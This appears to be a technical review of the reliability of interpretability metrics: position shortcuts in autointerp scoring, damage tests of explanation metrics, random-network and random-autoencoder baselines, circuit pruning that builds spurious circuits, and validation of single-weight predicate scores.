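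The figure of 0.979 is less certain because Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks. Chen reconstructed them from the program's code and had to infer which version had run. If the marks in inactive passages fell at random positions instead, the centre rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs. The counting rule doesn't depend on those positions, so its result is better evidence that the marks reveal the answer.

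The language models may not have used the shortcut. For each of three models, 16 passages had a centre mark that pointed to the wrong answer, and the models answered 14, 14 and 15 of them correctly. But this is a small sample, and the models did somewhat better on features where the counting rule worked well. Chen leaves open whether they used the number of marks. Either way, a score of 0.838 is weak evidence for an explanation when a rule that ignores the explanation scores higher. Drawing new passages with the same program wouldn't help, because their marks would follow the same pattern.

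OpenAI's 2023 simulation benchmark has a related weakness. Its score pools the tokens from all of a neuron's passages, so a simulator gets credit for recognising an active passage even if it can't tell which tokens activate the neuron. The data list each neuron's five most strongly activating passages first. Predicting activity throughout those five and nowhere else gives an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the passages, so it can't have used this rule.

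### What survives on natural text

To remove the position cue, Chen cut 64-token windows from ordinary web text, with the peak activation at a random position. Each of 49 features had about five windows in which it was active and five chosen at random. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between given answers instead of generating text, simulated the activations from the explanations.

Jev's simulations had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations. When Chen shuffled the explanations so that Jev worked from the wrong ones, the correlation fell to 0.013. The best rule that used position alone reached 0.015. Jev's score therefore depends almost entirely on having the right explanation. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller open model, also passed this control, with 0.194 for the real explanations and 0.019 for shuffled ones.

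These correlations can't be compared with the balanced accuracies from fuzzing, because the task and the scorer are different. A fairer comparison is with Jev's average on the stored passages, which was 0.478 for the same 49 features. Jev scored lower on natural windows for 44 of them. Some of the drop may come from changes in the length of the windows or the mix of active and inactive passages. The two sets of scores ranked the features fairly similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.732. A test that Chen planned in advance didn't show that the shortcut changes the ranking, but one scorer and 49 features aren't enough to rule that out.

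For fuzzing, Chen proposes giving each inactive passage the pattern of marks from a randomly chosen active passage. Any rule based only on the marks would then score 0.5 on average. This follows mathematically, but Chen hasn't built or tested such a dataset.

Weight scores involve no marked passages and no judge, so they can't have this flaw. It would still be a useful control to shuffle the predicates, scoring each weight with one written for another weight in the same layer. This is a harder test than using a random predicate, because many weights may matter at the same positions, such as commas or line breaks. If borrowed predicates often passed, a high score might show only that a predicate picks out places where many weights matter. The robustness checks that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe vary the threshold, the language model and the number of candidates, but not the pairing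 of weights and predicates.

### Damaged explanations that keep their scores

Even with well-chosen test items, a score's formula may fail to distinguish a good explanation from a bad one. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 metrics by damaging correct explanations in two ways, both of which change the labels that show which inputs contain the concept. In the missing-labels test, they removed half of these labels at random, which makes the explanation too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they kept all the correct labels and added about as many wrong ones at random, which makes it too broad.

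A good metric should give the damaged explanation a lower score. Oikarinen and colleagues required a fall of more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons. They applied this standard both to real neurons and to simulated ones that matched a concept perfectly. Only five metrics clearly passed:

| Result | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Passed both tests | Correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union (the Jaccard index), area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) |
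| Inconclusive | WPMI (a measure of mutual information), inverse AUPRC |
| Failed with missing labels | Precision, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUC, mean activation difference |
| Failed with extra labels | Recall, balanced accuracy, area under the ROC curve (AUC), correlation on top-and-random samples |
| Failed both tests | Accuracy, rank correlation, rank correlation on top-and-random samples |

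Most failures occur because neurons and features are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on 10 tokens out of 10,000, and an explanation matches exactly those 10. If the explanation also matched 10 inactive tokens, half of its matches would be wrong, and its F1 score would fall from 1 to 0.67. Its balanced accuracy would fall only from 1 to 0.9995, because it would still match all 10 active tokens and exclude 9,980 of the 9,990 inactive ones.

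Sampling can also make a good metric unreliable. Correlation passes when the inputs are a fair sample, but it fails the extra-labels test under top-and-random sampling, where half the inputs are those with the strongest activations. OpenAI's simulation scores used this kind of sampling, which, according to Oikarinen and colleagues, explains why GPT-2 explanations with very high simulation scores could have relatively low F1 scores in later work.

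Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the metrics on neurons with known functions, such as the output neurons of image classifiers, to see whether correct explanations scored higher than incorrect ones. Ordinary correlation did best, at 0.88 out of 1, but reached only 0.66 on top-and-random samples. They describe their damage tests as a minimum requirement, so a metric that passes may still have other faults.

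The same tests can be applied on paper to the weight score, which wasn't among the 18 metrics. If the effects at different positions add up, the score s is the share of a weight's net effect that falls where the predicate is true. Making the predicate false at half of those positions, chosen at random, halves the score on average, so the missing-labels test causes no difficulty. For the extra-labels test, let p be the predicate's coverage. Doubling it at random adds a share p/(1 − p) of the remaining positions and, on average, the same share of the remaining effect:

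new score = s + (1 − s) × p/(1 − p)

A predicate that scores 0.80 and covers 10% of positions scores 0.82 on average after the damage, even though half of the positions it covers are now arbitrary. The same increase would appear on every slice, so rescoring can't reveal the problem. The score resembles recall, which measures how much of the activity an explanation covers and ignores how much else it covers. The correlation between the predicate and the KL divergence at each position would be useful and easy to add, since the program already has both.

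### Readable features in untrained networks

A score may also reflect something real that the network never learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with versions that had random weights. Some versions had the model's weights from before training, and others had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones.

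For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations of 100 features and then judged them by fuzzing. The scores were often similar for trained and random models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, even if that token had appeared before. The scores then fell to near chance.

This control suggests why random networks score so well. Even in an untrained network, a token such as "papers" always enters as the same vector, and an autoencoder can learn to recognise what the random layers turn that vector into. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature's strongest examples all involve "papers" and another's all involve "trainers". An explanation that names the word may be perfectly accurate on any amount of fresh text, but it isn't evidence that the network learned anything.

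Heap and colleagues could separate the two kinds of model by measuring how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If qₜ is the share of the activation that falls on token t, the entropy is:

entropy = −Σ qₜ ln qₜ

The entropy is 0 if a feature is active on a single token and ln 10 (about 2.3) if it is equally active on ten. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, where features are usually more abstract. It was generally lower in random models and didn't rise in the same way. Some features in the trained models had both high entropy and good explanations.

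Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanation scores did distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers, and they found a larger gap in their own smallest models. They also cite a study in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They claim that a high average score isn't enough to show that autoencoders find something in trained language models, not that autoencoders find nothing there.

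This matters for single weights because most of the predicates in Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's study check for one token or a short list. In a sparse network, a weight could matter at only a few tokens because its channel is zero everywhere else, even if training had nothing to do with it. The low rates in the dense models don't rule this out, since those models have no comparable limit on their connections. A better control would keep the same number of nonzero weights but randomise their positions and values. The effects should then be measured by KL divergence, because a random network's loss is so poor that a change in it means little.

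### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction in the model's activations. The researchers fixed one or the other at random values and trained the rest. In a third version, the decoder's directions could move, but only while their cosine similarity to their random starting values stayed at 0.8 or more.

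The main results are for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. The table gives averages over three training runs of one autoencoder design. Probing measures how well a single feature identifies a concept, where guessing scores 0.5. Editing measures whether changing the features can, for example, change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan without also changing its answer for the language Parisians speak.

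| Autoencoder | Share of variance reproduced | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

According to the abstract, the baselines match fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the probing and editing figures come from different baselines, and no single baseline does that well on every measure. In significance tests across several models and designs, reported in an appendix, the trained autoencoder did significantly better in all 30 comparisons for reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison had only three runs per autoencoder, so the tests could easily have missed real differences in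 the rest.

GPT-4o-mini described 200 features from each autoencoder and used the descriptions to sort passages into active and inactive ones. The resulting interpretability score needs particular care because it depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and the baseline closest to 0.90 has a fully trained encoder. That baseline's decoder isn't very random either. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

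Fixing the encoder at random values is a much stricter test. Only about 30% of the resulting features scored above 0.7, which is far worse than a trained autoencoder, whose features averaged 0.90. Even so, 30% is a surprisingly high share of readable features for random activation patterns. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

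They also consider the objection that an autoencoder may represent a concept with a group of features instead of a single one. When they let probes use five features, the trained autoencoders scored 3.0% to 7.9% higher than the best baseline. They think this advantage is too small to support the objection, though it is consistent. They emphasise that they are criticising the evaluation methods, not autoencoders in general.

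Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid part of this problem by scoring the weights as they are, without training a second network. The units they score therefore come from the language model, not from the tool used to study it.

### A circuit for a nonsense task

Some searches can construct a result that wasn't already in the model. Drori, who trained the two story models, tested this using Gao and colleagues' method for pruning a weight-sparse model down to the circuit for a task. In one task, the model read a phrase such as "when Rita went home," and had to continue with the pronoun, "he" or "she", that matched the name. A circuit of about 10 parts, or nodes, was enough to do this.

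Drori then changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names. There is no reason to expect a language model to have learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95% accuracy. The circuit was three times as large as the one for the real task, which Drori finds somewhat reassuring. But in a network with 1,000 nodes, the search can choose 30 of them in about 10⁵⁷ ways.

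Another test compared pruned circuits with the full model on a new kind of prompt. For "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the right continuation is "him", because the pronoun should match the first name. The two names had opposite genders in all the prompts used for pruning, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. This shortcut fails when both names have the same gender.

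On same-gender prompts, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points and kept the 77 circuits that did well enough on the original task. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts. Testing them on fresh opposite-gender prompts would not have revealed this failure.

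Some components also changed roles after pruning. One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned network but not in the original. In another case, an attention head that focused on the name in the original network spread its attention evenly in the pruned one. The pruned network got the same information another way.

Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, and says one can learn little from the results about whether weight-sparse training is promising. In his version of the algorithm, he set the switched-off parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average activations. He chose zero because it usually produced smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages might have given more faithful ones. His experiments are therefore only indirect evidence about the circuits that Gao and colleagues published.

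A commenter on Drori's post, who had seen similar failures in work on parameter decomposition, suggested that they happen because a search free to switch off any parts can choose parts whose effects cancel out in just the way that produces the desired answer. The commenter's remedy is to switch off many different subsets of the parts outside the circuit, chosen at random or by an adversary trained to make the circuit fail. A faithful circuit should work whichever of those parts are missing. The adversary should have to use the same subset for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise in individual prompts.

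Most of this doesn't apply to the scores for single weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim remove one weight at a time and leave the rest of the model intact, so they don't search for removals that cancel out, and the other parts keep their normal roles. They do search through up to 100 predicates, and picking the best one inflates the score, but rescoring on held-out text reveals this inflation. Drori's findings are more relevant to the names that researchers give to circuits. A weight in the string-closing circuit may have a reliable score even if the circuit is an inaccurate account of how the model closes strings.

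### Other kinds of text

Drori's same-gender prompts revealed the shortcut because they differed from the prompts used in the search. Weight scores have not been tested this way, because all 12 slices for each model came from one corpus.

The Python model predicts English stories and French articles so badly that they would be a poor first test. Python from other sources, such as teaching notebooks, automated tests or code with the comments removed, would be more informative. The predicates should stay fixed, as they did in the original rescoring.

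A lower score on new text could have several causes. The weight might have almost no effect on that text, in which case the score is mostly noise and the predicate may still be correct. The weight might act at the same tokens as before, but in different proportions. Or it might act somewhere the predicate doesn't cover, which would mean the description was incomplete. Reporting the ablation effect and the positions with the highest KL divergence alongside each score would help distinguish these cases.

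### When a weight matters and what it does

A predicate that worked on every kind of text would still describe only when a weight matters, not what it does. Suppose one weight makes the names of popular packages more likely after "import", and another makes an opening bracket less likely there. The same predicate could be correct for both and score 1.00 each time. Someone who wanted to stop the model from suggesting a particular package would still need to know which weight affects package names.

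Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge this limit, and their data could support a further test. For some weights, they already show which next tokens change most in probability when the weight is removed. A language model could use such examples to predict which tokens will become more or less likely, and a program could check the predictions on held-out text. Swapping descriptions between weights that act at the same positions would then show whether the predictions depend on what each weight does.
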